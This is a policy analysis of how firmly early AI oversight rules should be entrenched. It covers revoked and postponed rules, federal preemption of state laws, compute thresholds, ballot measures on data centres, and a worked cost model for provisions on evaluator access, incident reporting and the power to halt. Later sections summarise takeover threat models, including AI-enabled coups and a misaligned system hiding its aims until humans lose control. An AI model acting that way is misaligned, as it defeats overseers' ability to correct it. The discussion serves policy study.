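| Adjustable schedule | A number staying too weak or too strict as knowledge improves | Attention to the number when the rule covers the wrong thing |
| Automatic formula | Old data deciding who must comply | A measure drifting away from the harm it stands for |
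| One-way amendment | Legislators weakening a protection | Excess strictness that only voters can undo, and disputes over the rule's purpose |
| Gradual entrenchment | Locking in a rule before anyone has tested it | Habitual renewals hardening a bad rule, or the early loss of a good one |
| Escape clause | A rule that does harm in a crisis | Governments stretching an emergency to cover permanent needs |

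## What has happened to the first rules on AI oversight

Governments and companies began writing rules for advanced AI in 2023 and gave them little formal protection. By August 2026, they or their successors had revoked, dropped, replaced or postponed the first four rules in the table. The fifth never had legal force.

| Rule | Adopted | What happened | What the change took |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | A new president's signature |
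| Anthropic's pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | September 2023 | Dropped in February 2026 | A decision by the company |
| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | Postponed, then replaced in May 2026 | Ordinary statutes |
| High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | 2024 | Postponed in July 2026 | The EU's ordinary legislative procedure |
| White House accord with six companies | September 2026 | Voluntary from the start | Nothing |

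### Corrections or weakened safeguards?

President Biden's order of October 2023 told companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual steps of arithmetic) and to share the results of their safety tests. The Republican platform of 2024 called the order an obstacle to innovation and promised to repeal it, which President Trump did on his first day in office. The order had lasted less than fifteen months, and the Commerce Department hadn't finished the regulation that would have made the reports routine. That was too short a time to show whether reporting burdened companies or helped officials spot a danger. Trump has since restored some federal oversight. In June 2026 he signed an order that set up federal reviews of new frontier models, the most capable ones, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption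 of state laws* (2026). Companies can decline those reviews, whereas the 2023 order relied on a law that let the government demand information.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They first postponed it from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the US Justice Department sued to stop it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on companies giving notice. Businesses had called the original vague and costly, while EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version removes "many important safety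 and testing requirements". Both complaints may be fair, but the original never took effect, so nobody has evidence about its effects.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council passed it in a package known as the Omnibus. The package took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most high-risk uses now have until December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. The delay corrects that fault in the timetable and leaves the main duties in place. Digital-rights groups called it a retreat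 under pressure from industry, and people who might have a claim under the rules do have to wait longer. But the Omnibus also tightened the act by adding bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised not to train or release more capable models without adequate safeguards, though nobody outside the company could enforce the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) covered the new policy, under which the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The case for the change is that a careful company that stops alone only gives the lead to less careful ones. The case against it is that the pledge was meant to hold despite competition, and it was foreseeable in 2023 that rivals would carry on. The new policy relies on published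 safety plans and risk reports, which give outsiders more information but don't oblige the company to stop. Of the four changes, this one most clearly removed a safeguard, even if the company's reasoning is sound.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord was in place within weeks, whereas a bill might have taken years. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, so a company that finds its auditor inconvenient can leave or do less than it agreed to.

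None of these rules was a proven mistake by the test used for Prohibition and the other historical cases. Two never applied, and the others ended before anyone had gathered evidence that both sides could accept. The list also favours rules that changed, because changes draw attention. California's 2025 law on frontier models is also an ordinary statute, and no federal statute had displaced it by the end of November 2026.

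### Locking in the absence of rules

A government can also entrench a decision not to regulate. The United States usually does this through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. A later Congress can repeal a preemption clause like any other provision, but a state legislature can't override it, even unanimously.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Budget bills of this type can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but a later bill to lift the moratorium would probably have needed sixty senators to end debate. The moratorium would have been easier to impose than to remove, much like the two-thirds votes in Proposition 13. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*,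 2026).

The administration then tried to get a similar result without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. Even if EPIC is wrong, this barrier would be weaker than a statute, because the next president could revoke the order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

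Sometimes a lack of rules persists even when no law prevents them. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill in 2026 that would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the proposal back.

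The industry's argument for preemption is that fifty sets of rules are costly and can contradict each other. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the group's economist assumed. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, gives a better example from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data they would need to do it.

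### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June 2026 draft bill. It would have blocked states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, but left in place laws on how people use AI. It would also have extended the cyber information-sharing law. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could still have enforced the federal standards.

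The sunset makes this much milder than the 2025 moratorium, because a stalemate in Congress would have given the states their powers back. Opponents still objected. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, called preemption a "generational mistake". Fiefia told a panel in Washington that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

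In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the largest models to report incidents and undergo independent audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview, adds that the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk". The July version barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but kept state rules on several other matters, including the protection of minors.

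On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that replaces this ceiling with a floor. State laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive, and the federal law would override weaker ones. Fiefia's proposal, which the July version would largely have blocked, might then be lawful.

A federal floor can be hard to apply because somebody has to decide which law protects more. Suppose the federal law required companies to report serious incidents within three days, and a state required them to report every incident within fifteen days, the deadline in Fiefia's bill. The state law covers more incidents but gives companies longer to report them. A judge could reasonably call it stronger or weaker, or let part of it stand. Companies might end up with the patchwork of laws they wanted to avoid, plus lawsuits over which parts apply. States also couldn't loosen a federal duty that turned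 out to be useless, so a floor, like California's privacy law, guards only against rules that are too weak.

The floor may not become law soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. From January the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to pass a bill through the House but not to end debate in the Senate or override a veto. At the Washington panel, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive law within a year.

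### How well the compute threshold tracks capability

Most of these laws apply their duties only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. Biden's order used 10^26, and so do California's and New York's laws, Fiefia's bill and the FRONTIER Act.

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, by delegated act |
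| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | The commerce secretary could have replaced it |
| California's frontier law | 10^26 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department |

The EU also allows exceptions to its number. A company whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one. The American number first appeared in Biden's order, where it was to apply until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. The department hadn't done so when Trump revoked the order. Legislators copied the number into statutes, so changing it there takes a new law.

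The weakness of any fixed number is that developers keep getting more out of the same amount of calculation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate has continued, the compute needed after *t* months to match a model that took 10^26 operations is:

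10^26 / 2^(*t*/8)

At this rate, the computation needed to match a model that Biden's order would only just have covered when he signed it in October 2023 falls to about 3.5 × 10^25 operations after one year, 1.25 × 10^25 after two and 4.4 × 10^24 after three. So by October 2026 a developer could match such a model while staying below even the EU's threshold. The estimate is uncertain. At the slowest rate in the estimated range, a halving every fourteen months, the figure after three years would be 1.7 × 10^25, still far below the American threshold but above the European one.

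Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and that DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V3 did better on most standard tests, yet only GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold for training compute. The threshold also leaves out the computation a model does while answering, which now accounts for much of the performance of models that work through a problem at length.

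A compute threshold is still useful for identifying the leading companies, because the developers with the strongest models have generally also used the most compute. A company can also estimate its compute before training starts, when it can't yet test the model for dangerous abilities. But a threshold is an unreliable way to find every model above a fixed level of danger. Several American proposals add a revenue test of $500 million a year for their heaviest duties, which spares small firms, even those with very capable models.

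### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in American towns can decide whether a company may build a data centre, the warehouse of computers used to train AI models, though not how it trains them. On 3 November 2026 they voted on 41 local measures on data centres in ten states and favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They passed five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums and several lesser restrictions, and defeated thirteen proposals that favoured data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

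Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began with citizens' petitions. It also repeats a campaign group's claim that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Even if that ratio is exaggerated, money had less influence here than in California's tax fights.

Supporters of the limits on data centres mostly talked about electricity bills, noise, water and secretive officials. The limits do little to control AI itself, because they apply to buildings, and a company that can't build in one town can usually look for another. Business groups think the towns have made an expensive mistake. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation puts past and planned investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030. Trenton, a small Ohio city, had told residents that the projects could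 let the city go a year without its general property tax and bring millions of dollars to local schools. Voters there banned large data centres anyway, with 80% in favour.

### How hard the data-centre measures are to undo

In Ohio, the state with the most measures, campaigners mainly amended city charters, which work as local constitutions. Residents of Grove City first asked for a moratorium and got one for a year. In WVXU's *From Trenton to Grove City, data centers are on Ohio ballots* (2026), one organiser explains that they then wanted "something more permanent", so they would not exhaust themselves each time a developer arrived.

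| Place | What voters adopted | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio cities | Charter amendments | A two-thirds vote of the council or a petition from 10% of electors, then a majority of voters |
| Kansas cities | Ordinances proposed by petition | A majority of voters at any time; the city's governing body alone after ten years |
| California cities | Ordinances adopted by voters | A majority of voters, unless the ordinance says otherwise |
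| Maine towns | Six-month moratoriums | They lapse unless renewed |

The Ohio row comes from the Ohio Constitution's *Amendments to charter*, and the California row from the California Elections Code. Press reports describe the Kansas measures as ten-year bans, which matches the period in the Kansas Legislature's *Petition for proposed ordinance* (2023). Under that rule, an ordinance remains in force after ten years, but the city's governing body can then repeal it without asking voters. Before then, the governing body can put a repeal on the ballot at any regular city election.

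Officials pay attention to whether they control a rule. In March 2026 the city council of Mason, Michigan, repealed its data-centre ordinance when opponents petitioned for a public vote on it, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The mayor said the council could pass a new ordinance at its next meeting, whereas waiting for the vote would have suspended the rules for five months.

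Voters face low formal barriers to repealing a ban. Trenton's council had rejected the petition for its ban because it thought 820 signatures were needed, 10% of the city's 8,197 registered voters. The Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the 10% applied to the 1,277 people who had voted in the previous general election, so 128 signatures were enough (WVXU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026)). Under that ruling, a few hundred residents could put a repeal on the ballot, though the number rises with turnout. Persuading a majority would be harder. The ten charter amendments that ban data centres outright or above a certain size all have at least 61% of the vote (WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026)). Grove City's amendment, which lets voters approve or refuse each large development separately, won 54.6%. It is also the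 easiest to adapt to if opinion changes, because residents can approve one project without repealing anything.

Most of the Ohio bans apply to data centers above 25 megawatts. That threshold is now in the charters, so a council that wanted to raise it to 30 would need another citywide vote. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, written for developers, reports criticism that such thresholds lack a clear technical basis, are hard to measure and rest on old data on facility size. The threshold also encourages developers to build several smaller sites instead of one large one. A woman who wrote the ordinance in Ottawa, Kansas, welcomes that, telling O'Shea Becker in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban* that no single city should carry the whole burden.

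The larger costs of a mistake may come from projects already under way. Urbana, Ohio, banned data centres above 7.5 megawatts while a developer, Thor Equities, was suing it over earlier restrictions. The city could owe more than $100 million if it keeps fighting the suit and loses, and Thor has offered to pay $50 million if the city lets it build, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). In Piqua, officials couldn't say whether the new ban affects a $1 billion centre for Meta that the city had already approved. According to the National Law Review article, state law will probably protect many existing approvals, and finished data centres may become more valuable as new ones get harder to build. If so, their owners will gain from the bans as the first taxi-licence holders gained from a limit on taxis, and may come to defend rules the industry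 spent heavily trying to defeat.

Edgerton, Kansas, will vote on a ten-year ban in the spring, and campaigners in Columbus, Ohio's capital, are collecting signatures for a 25-megawatt limit in its charter (WVXU's *Columbus could see ballot issue banning large data centers in 2027* (2026)). The group behind many of the Ohio measures also wants the same limit in the state constitution. It would have needed 413,487 signatures for 2026. It is now aiming for 2027, when it will need more because of high turnout in the 2026 election. The limit would also bind cities that want data centres. Removing it would take a three-fifths vote in each chamber of the legislature or a signature drive of similar size, followed by a statewide vote.

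## Deciding how firmly to fix an AI oversight rule: a worked example

The first rules on AI oversight had little formal protection, and most lasted less than three years. People who agree about the dangers of AI disagree about whether the next rules should be harder to change. Some want to make safeguards hard to change while they have the votes. Others want early rules to stay easy to change, because knowledge of AI is poor and goes out of date quickly. A middle group would protect a law's aims and institutions but keep its methods and numbers easy to revise.

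### The case for fixing safeguards now

The people who want a safeguard removed may be much more powerful in ten years than they are now. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a coup or a machine revolt. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems did most of that work, a government could ignore its citizens with few consequences, much as some states that live on oil revenue do now. AI companies would meanwhile use their growing wealth to shape regulation, which would make them richer still. Elections might continue, but voters could no longer use them to change course.

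Power could also change hands faster. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, the research group Forethought judges leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials most likely to seize power with AI. A traditional coup needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. An AI workforce might obey a single leader, and a few people might have sole access to its skills in weapons or hacking. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that a company could acquire such abilities through internal use, before it releases anything outsiders could examine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a country or company could make a temporary lead permanent, for instance by influencing regulation.

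These writers mostly recommend audits, oversight and rules against misuse. A supermajority requirement is an inference from their work, though a natural one, because protection is easiest to win before its opponents grow strong. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, since companies will try harder to get around a limit the more it costs them. They also warn that relying on the state for protection against AI companies makes people more dependent on the state. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, the companies may never become strong enough to block a repeal or force one.

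### The case for keeping early rules easy to change

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that lawmakers are far more likely to go wrong by hurrying than by waiting. Once a statute passes, businesses reorganise around it, and compliance professionals come to defend it. A bad law can also spread. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and it put flame-retardant chemicals in homes before people understood how they harmed health.

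Dickinson and Frazier would leave most AI harms to the courts, which already have law on defective products, negligence and defamation. Judges rule on harm that has happened, so they don't have to predict it, and lawsuits bring out facts about what failed. Where a statute is necessary, Dickinson and Frazier want it to have sunset, sunrise and review clauses. They doubt that American legislators will write such laws, because voters reward visible action.

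Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also wants standards to develop from experience and lawsuits. But in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark that Shapira hosted and published, he conceded that liability works badly for extreme risks because the damages could exceed the wealth of the largest company. He also told the podcast host Wiblin that he worries about dangerous "power imbalances" if AI companies reach market values of $50 trillion. The people who want flexible rules therefore accept part of the argument for acting early.

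### The case for fixing aims and leaving methods open

Schrepel, who would leave technical thresholds to regulators, argues in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* that several bodies should also be able to start a revision of the rules once harm or capability passes a set level. These could include a national authority that sees harm, a technical body that detects a jump in capability, or a civil-society group that documents bias.

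In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes writing future changes into today's law. For example, a legislature could pass duties now that take effect only when models reach a stated level of ability. Companies would know the duties in advance, and legislators would not have to face what he calls a new cadre of billionaires ready to capture regulation. But the legislature would have to choose that level before knowing which abilities will matter.

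It can also be hard to distinguish an aim from a method. A company that can't abolish an evaluator's right of access may instead persuade the regulator to define "access" as a half-day visit.

### What waiting could cost

Much of the dispute is about whether legislators will still be able to protect a good rule in a few years. For a rule with a 30% chance of being wrong, the cost formula gives about 1.9 for a two-year trial followed by entrenchment, compared with 3.25 for the best choice on the first day.

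That calculation assumed that nobody could stop legislators from entrenching the rule after the trial. If a company had become strong enough to stop them, a simple majority could still repeal a good rule, and the chance of repeal would be 50% instead of 10%. The table shows how likely a company must be to gain that power before waiting is the worse choice. The first column gives the harm from losing a good rule, measured in years of living with a wrong one.

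| Loss if a good rule goes | Best choice today | Waiting, if nobody can block entrenchment | Waiting is worse if the chance of a block is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.25 | 1.93 | 52% |
| 20 | 5.0 | 3.26 | 35% |
| 50 | 7.1 | 7.25 | Any chance |

Two people can therefore agree on how little anyone knows and how fast companies are growing, yet give opposite advice because they estimate the loss differently.

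### A statute with four provisions

Imagine a country whose constitution lets parliament protect chosen parts of a statute, so that changing them takes three fifths or two thirds of its members. Parliament is considering these provisions:

- Independent evaluators may test the most capable models, both before release and while developers use them internally.
- Developers must report serious incidents to a regulator within 72 hours.
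- These duties, and the power to halt, apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- A named official may order a developer to stop running a system, and nobody may hand that decision to a machine.

### Access for evaluators

The aim is fairly settled, since six large companies accepted an external auditor in the White House accord of September 2026, though only voluntarily. How much access evaluators should have is still an open question. An evaluator who can only question a finished model learns much less than one who can see how the developer uses it internally.

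Evaluators would defend this provision whether or not the audits were useful, because their income would depend on it. Dickinson and Frazier warn that a government that requires audits without paying for people able to judge them gets only the appearance of oversight. They compare this to American environmental impact statements, which can cost $250,000 to $2 million each and have continued for decades with little information about their benefits.

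The provision may conflict with the constitution's protection of property, since companies will say that inspections expose their trade secrets. The first draft should therefore include the exceptions. The regulator could require testing on secure premises, suspend an evaluator who leaks information, and use staff with security clearance for military systems. Parliament would protect the right of access and let the regulator decide who qualifies as an evaluator and how evaluators test.

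### Incident reporting

Few people oppose incident reporting in principle, and few would make money from it, so the main risk is that nobody reads the reports. The definition of an incident needs more thought. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a database of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A reporting law that covered only malfunctions could have missed more than half of these incidents.

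The deadline is also debatable. EU rules for financial firms already use 72 hours for some incident reports, and Schrepel objects that a model could spread around the world and do harm in that time. But a shorter deadline would produce more reports with less information in them.

Reporting also conflicts with liability law, because a company that expects to see its report in court will write as little as possible. An exception could keep prompt and honest reports from being used as evidence, while leaving the company liable for the harm. The regulator would set the deadline and the definition, and a review clause would require a check every two years on whether the reports had led to anything.

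### The compute threshold

This is the least settled provision. Its critics expect it to fail in opposite ways, and both could happen at once. Dickinson and Frazier think that as training runs grow, rules written for a few giant models will cover many ordinary ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worry that efficiency gains, which they estimate at about threefold a year, will let dangerous models fall below the threshold.

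Firms just below the threshold would defend it, while firms above it would like their smaller rivals to carry the same burden. The other three provisions depend on this number, so if it is wrong, they all cover the wrong models. The regulator should therefore be able to change it, and should have to decide by a set date whether to do so.

### The power to halt a system

Most people would accept that someone should be able to stop a dangerous AI system, but they disagree about who should decide and on what evidence. The official who holds this power gains the most from it, and a head of state who could halt other people's systems while running his own would have a powerful weapon. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that fear of misuse could lead governments to overcorrect, ending in an entrenched totalitarian regime.

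The limits on this power therefore need as much protection as the power itself. An order could lapse after 30 days unless parliament renewed it, a court could review it within days, and it could apply to the government's own systems on the same terms. The provision would also need to fit the constitution's emergency powers and its rules on compensation. Hospitals and electricity companies would need a short period to switch to a backup, and their contracts should cover what happens if a system stops. Argentina's government refused to make such plans for the end of its dollar peg.

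### Choosing the majorities

The table applies the cost formula to each provision, with the same delays and chances of repeal as before. Here *p* is the chance that the provision is wrong, *h* is the harm a wrong provision does each year, and *L* is the loss if a good one is repealed. The inputs are illustrative, and the lowest cost in each row is in bold.

| Provision | *p* | *h* | *L* | Simple majority | Three fifths | Two thirds |
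|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of access | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 4.4 | **3.0** | 3.2 |
| Duty to report | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.4 | **1.1** | 1.4 |
| The number 10^26 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | **1.8** | 4.1 | 9.6 |
| Power to halt | 0.3 | 2 | 50 | 18.7 | 11.8 | **10.7** |

The size of the majority required hardly matters for incident reporting, so a drafter short of votes could leave the reporting rule as ordinary law. For the power to halt, good limits help more than a higher majority. Raising the requirement from three fifths to two thirds saves about 1, while limits that halved the yearly harm of a badly designed power would save 3.6.

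Small changes in the inputs change which threshold is best. Someone who distrusts early rules might put the chance that the right of access is wrong at 0.5, which would make a simple majority best, at 3.5. Someone who fears a permanent loss of control might keep *p* at 0.2 but set the cost of losing the right at 50, which would make two thirds best, at 6.4.

The next table shows the settings that seem to follow from each position. None of the writers has drafted this statute.

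| Provision | Fix safeguards now | Keep rules easy to change | Fix aims, leave methods open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of access | Two thirds, including what evaluators may inspect | Ordinary law that starts when the regulator has the staff and expires after four years | Three fifths for the right; the regulator sets the methods |
| Duty to report | Two thirds | Ordinary law with a sunset clause, and lawsuits to bring out the facts | Three fifths for the duty; the regulator sets the deadline and definition |
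| The number 10^26 | Two thirds to raise it, the regulator alone to lower it | No number, or one that expires after two years | The regulator adjusts it, and other bodies can force a review |
| Power to halt | Two thirds, with no expiry | Court orders, or a temporary emergency power | Two thirds for the power and its limits; ordinary law for procedure |

### A provision that proves wrong after two years

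Suppose developers can soon match a 10^26 model with a ninth of the computation, as they would after two years at the rate Scher and colleagues use. If changing the threshold requires a two-thirds vote, the formula's assumed delay is twelve years. A sunset clause would end the old threshold at about the right time, but would leave none in place until parliament agreed on another. A regulator could change the threshold within months, but might also leave it alone for fifty years, as the US Treasury has with its cash-reporting limit. One remedy is for a technical body to propose a threshold each year, which would take effect after 90 days unless the regulator or parliament rejected it and gave reasons.

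Suppose instead that an evaluator's employee leaks a model to a foreign government. If parliament has protected the inspection methods as well as the right to inspect, it needs a two-thirds vote to move the testing somewhere safer. If it has protected only the right, the regulator can suspend the evaluator and change the method in a week.

The right of access could also be the mistake, because the tests might reveal nothing useful. Under the formula's assumptions, a three-fifths requirement would then keep the tests going for five years, compared with two under a simple majority. The country would pay for three more years of pointless audits, but it could afford that loss, which is a good reason to entrench access rather than the compute threshold.

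### A powerful actor that wants a sound provision gone

Suppose the evaluators are doing good work and the country's largest AI company wants to be rid of them. Assume its influence raises the chance of repeal from 50% to 90% under a simple majority, from 25% to 50% under three fifths, and from 10% to 30% under two thirds. The expected costs for the right of access rise to 7.6, 5.0 and 4.8 respectively, so two thirds becomes slightly better than three fifths.

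But a clever company would leave the protected right alone and ask the regulator to raise the compute threshold above its own models, so that the right no longer covered them. If that is as easy as winning a simple majority, the chance of losing a good provision is 90% again, while correcting a bad one still takes a three-fifths vote. The cost is then 8.2, which is worse than with no entrenchment at all. Leaving the threshold unprotected therefore weakens every provision that depends on it. The protected text could close this gap by always covering, for example, the five developers that use the most computation, whatever the threshold is.

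The company could also get the evaluators' budget cut. To guard against this, Parliament could fund them through a levy on developers and include the levy in the protected text. Forethought recommends that several parties have access to the strongest systems, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. By the same reasoning, several evaluators would be harder to capture than one.

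A sunset clause favours such a company, because it only has to stop a renewal. Strict, entrenched rules can favour powerful interests too. Ball predicted that businesses threatened by AI would use a licensing system as a "cudgel" against new technology. A government will probably want to keep the power to halt but remove the limits on that power. Removing them would be easier if the statute entrenched the power and left the limits in ordinary law.

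### A prohibition with its exit written in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. Under its *Statement on Superintelligence*, the ban would be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be built safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right.

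The ban is "not lifted before" the conditions are met, so they are necessary for lifting it, but nothing obliges anyone to lift it afterwards. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide whether they have been met, though several people have suggested who could.

| Who would certify | Where the idea comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts with no money at stake | Tegmark, on the model of the US drug regulator | They need an agreed standard of safety |
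| A council of experts appointed by governments | An option Finke considers | Governments that weigh the risks differently may feel overruled |
| The governments that lead the agreement, at first the US and China | Implied by the draft of Scher and colleagues | They could lift the ban when it suits them |
| A new body that proposes conditions for governments to accept | Finke's recommendation | Governments may never agree |

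Finke expects interested parties to pressure any certifier. Companies would spend heavily to satisfy a condition on paper, and somebody who profited from the ban might work to keep it. If the test were a period without AI incidents, that person could cause an incident.

Public buy-in is even harder to certify. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports polling from the institute in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. In the debate, Tegmark cited a poll in which 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The two polls measured different things, and supporters of a ban supplied both. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to gain influence over culture, so the companies that want the ban lifted could help produce the public consent needed to lift it.

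Ball objects more to the provision for lifting the ban than to the ban itself. He wrote that he would have stayed silent about a statement that superintelligence should never be built. He argues that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe without building much of it, and that under a ban only an approved group could do so, which would give that group a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the call for a ban, was surprised because he had thought the provision was a concession to people like Ball.

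Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a good defence of a petition, but legislators have to define their terms. In the debate he suggested that a law could avoid defining superintelligence by requiring developers to show that a system won't cause specified harms. Scher and colleagues draft a more detailed ban. It would forbid training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Both limits would last as long as necessary, possibly decades. The conditions they suggest for lifting the limits include many years of success in safety research. They accept that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but think an uncontrolled race is more likely to produce one.

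*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology and may drive it underground or offshore. American Prohibition had that effect, but a still is easy to hide, while training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues rely on this difference to detect cheating. They also admit that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually be enough, so they want to restrict research as well.

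Finke found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed set criteria for ending them once they had achieved their purpose. He recommends limiting AI development for five years while a new organisation drafts the conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments can't agree on the conditions, they can extend the limit by two years or end it. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre. Under Finke's plan, a deadlock ends the limit because an extension needs agreement, whereas under the statement a deadlock keeps the ban. As with a sunset clause, the better default depends on whether losing a good limit would be worse than keeping a bad one.

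### Where the historical comparison is weak

AI changes faster than the things the historical rules governed. The longest delay between evidence of harm and correction was about seven years, under Prohibition, and the 0.5% alcohol limit meant the same thing throughout. If the computation needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, a compute threshold would be too high by a factor of about 1,400 after seven years. That trend may not last, but even a much slower one would make a delay more harmful than any of the historical cases suggests.

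People could also correct all of the historical mistakes, however late. Some writers on AI think that one mistake with AI could be final. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out their argument, including the claims that nobody can learn from an extinction and that a system with the wrong aims would hide them until people had lost control. If so, people could not begin the usual sequence of seeing the harm, gathering evidence and changing the rule. Ball answers that nobody has explained persuasively how AI would cause extinction.

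The cost formula is little help here because it is useful only for provisions whose failure people would survive and could put right. If the loss from repealing a sound rule is unlimited, the highest majority always comes out best, however likely the rule is to be wrong. But if an overcorrection could end in a permanent dictatorship, the harm from a wrong rule is unlimited too, and the formula gives no answer.

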